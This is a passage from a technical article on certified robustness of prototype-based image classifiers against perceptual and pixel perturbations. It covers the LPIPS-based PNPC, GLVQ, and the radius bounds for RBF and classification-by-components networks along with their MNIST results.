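That result comes from a ResNet-50 that Laidlaw and his co-authors trained on perceptual attacks. Its accuracy is 71.6% on clean images and 9.8% under their strongest attack, which raises the classifier's loss while penalising any LPIPS distance above the limit. Under the same attack, the perceptual PNPC has 70.3% accuracy. The true robust accuracy of PNPC therefore lies between 40.5% and 70.3%, and even the lower bound is far above the ResNet-50's upper bound of 9.8%.

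The comparison favours PNPC in one respect, because PNPC classifies images by the same kind of distance that limits the attack. An attacker therefore uses up the permitted distance by moving the features towards a wrong prototype. The ResNet-50 computes its own features, which may change a lot while the LPIPS distance stays small.

The advantage disappears when the attacker's limit applies to pixels. The table gives the perceptual PNPC's accuracy under such attacks.

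| ℓ∞ size | Accuracy | ℓ2 size | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 49% | 0.14 | 51% |
| 2/255 | 23% | 0.25 | 29% |
| 4/255 | 2% | 0.5 | 5% |
| 8/255 | 0% | 1 | 0% |

An ℓ∞ attack of size 8/255 changes no pixel value by more than about 3% of its range, yet the classifier gets every image wrong. The network from Laidlaw et al. still has 28.7% accuracy at that size. The older prototype models also do better against the larger pixel attacks, although they are much less accurate on clean images. For example, at ℓ2 size 0.25, the pixel-based GLVQ model has an exact robust accuracy of 37.9%, while the perceptual PNPC has at most 29%.

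These failures are consistent with the certificate. If the certified radius is 0.5 and both figures refer to the same test images, a perturbation of ℓ2 length 0.25 changed the predicted label of some certified images. It must then have moved their features by at least 0.5, twice its own length. AlexNet reacts strongly to certain small pixel changes, so LPIPS does too. The human study showed that LPIPS works well on average for several types of attack, but a certificate depends on the worst case, and in some directions the LPIPS distance is large even though the images look almost the same.

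Laidlaw and his co-authors found that training against perceptual attacks also protects a network against other types of attack, including ℓ2 and ℓ∞. The perceptual PNPC is much more robust in LPIPS but lacks this wider protection. Voráček and Hein conclude that it remains open whether robustness in LPIPS carries over to other kinds of perturbation.

### Guarantees for radial basis function networks

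Many deep prototype networks compute an input's similarity to every prototype and add up the similarities with class-dependent weights, instead of using the nearest-prototype rule. Saralajew and colleagues (2024) point out that this classification head is a radial basis function (RBF) network, an older type of classifier in which each stored point responds most strongly to nearby inputs. They derive a certificate for a version called classification-by-components (CBC).

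A component w_k is a stored point that doesn't belong to any one class. Its similarity to the input is

s_k = exp(−‖x − w_k‖ / σ_k),

which is 1 when x coincides with w_k and falls towards 0 with distance, more slowly for a larger width σ_k. Each class c has a weight b_ck for every component, and these weights add up to 1. It also has a number q_ck between 0 and 1 for how far the component should be present (1) or absent (0). The score of the class is

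p_c = Σ_k b_ck ( q_ck s_k + (1 − q_ck)(1 − s_k) ),

and the class with the highest score wins. A closed ring, for example, could count towards a nine when it is present and towards a four when it is absent.

The certificate again starts from the triangle inequality. A perturbation of length r changes every distance by at most r, so it multiplies or divides every similarity by at most z = exp(r/σ), where σ is the smallest of the widths. If the classes use only the presence of components, the score of the right class y is still at least p_y/z, and that of another class c is at most p_c · z. The label can't change while p_y/z > p_c · z, that is, while

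r < (σ/2) · ln(p_y / p_c)

for every other class c. With one component per class and equal widths, ln(p_y/p_c) equals (d⁻ − d⁺)/σ for the nearest wrong class, and the radius is (d⁻ − d⁺)/2. The hypothesis margin is therefore a special case of this bound.

When absence also counts, the score of the right class falls if an unwanted component comes closer. Write P_c for the sum of b_ck q_ck s_k over the components, N_c for the sum of b_ck (1 − q_ck) s_k, and M_c for the sum of b_ck (1 − q_ck). The score is then P_c + M_c − N_c, and the same argument gives the condition

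(P_y + N_c) + (M_y − M_c) z − (N_y + P_c) z² > 0.

The largest safe z is the positive root of this quadratic expression, and σ ln z is the radius for class c. The certificate is the smallest radius over all the other classes.

A second theorem covers squared distances, as in the common Gaussian form of an RBF network. This includes robust soft LVQ with the same number of prototypes in each class, which the 2020 theorem couldn't certify. But squaring makes the bound depend on the distance to the farthest component, because the same perturbation can change a squared distance more when the distance is large. For a Gaussian network that uses only presence, with the farthest component 10 away, certifying a radius of 1 requires ln(p_y/p_c) to reach 46/σ, even if that component hardly affects the scores.

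### What the RBF certificate achieves on MNIST

The bound is negative for misclassified inputs, so training can maximise it directly, with a cap as in PNPC. Saralajew and colleagues tested this loss on MNIST with 20 components and compared it with GLVQ using two prototypes per class. The table gives percentages averaged over five training runs. The robust accuracies are for ℓ2 perturbations of size 1, and the attack is AutoAttack. GLVQ's certificate is the hypothesis margin. "Tangent" marks models whose components are subspaces, as in GTLVQ.

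| Model | Clean | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLVQ | 80.5 | 59.6 | 32.3 |
| RBF network | 92.2 | 61.9 | – |
| CBC | 87.4 | 68.1 | 0.2 |
| CBC with robust loss | 87.8 | 62.8 | 15.2 |
| CBC, tangent | 95.9 | 84.5 | 0.0 |
| CBC, tangent, with robust loss | 91.9 | 70.8 | 1.6 |

The robust loss raises CBC's certified accuracy from almost nothing to 15.2%, but accuracy under attack falls by 5 points, and by nearly 14 points for the tangent version. The classifier has apparently become easier to fool, even though more of its correct predictions can be certified. Training on a loose bound carries this risk because it may improve the bound without making the classifier more robust.

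GLVQ is less accurate than the best CBC model but certifies twice as many images. Saralajew and colleagues attribute CBC's deficit to repeated use of the triangle inequality. They give the same explanation for the very low figures of the tangent models, where the theorem halves the radius once more. This extra halving seems unnecessary, because the distance to a subspace changes by at most r when the input moves by r, and the proof for unsquared distances needs nothing else.

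The researchers also write that they don't know why all the shallow models, including those trained without the robust loss, withstand attacks fairly well. The certificates can't explain this robustness, since they are close to zero for some of the most robust models in the table.

When a neural network supplies the features, the theorem covers only changes in feature space, and extending it to changes in the image again requires a limit on L. The accurate deep version in the same paper lacks even the feature-space guarantee, because it measures similarity by normalised dot products instead of the exponential function that the theorems assume. It reaches 87.8% accuracy on a set of bird photographs, 3.5 points more than PIPNet, an earlier deep prototype network with the same feature extractor. Saralajew and colleagues also tried the exponential function on deep features, but they couldn't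 train such models reliably because the widths sometimes became so small that the components stopped learning.
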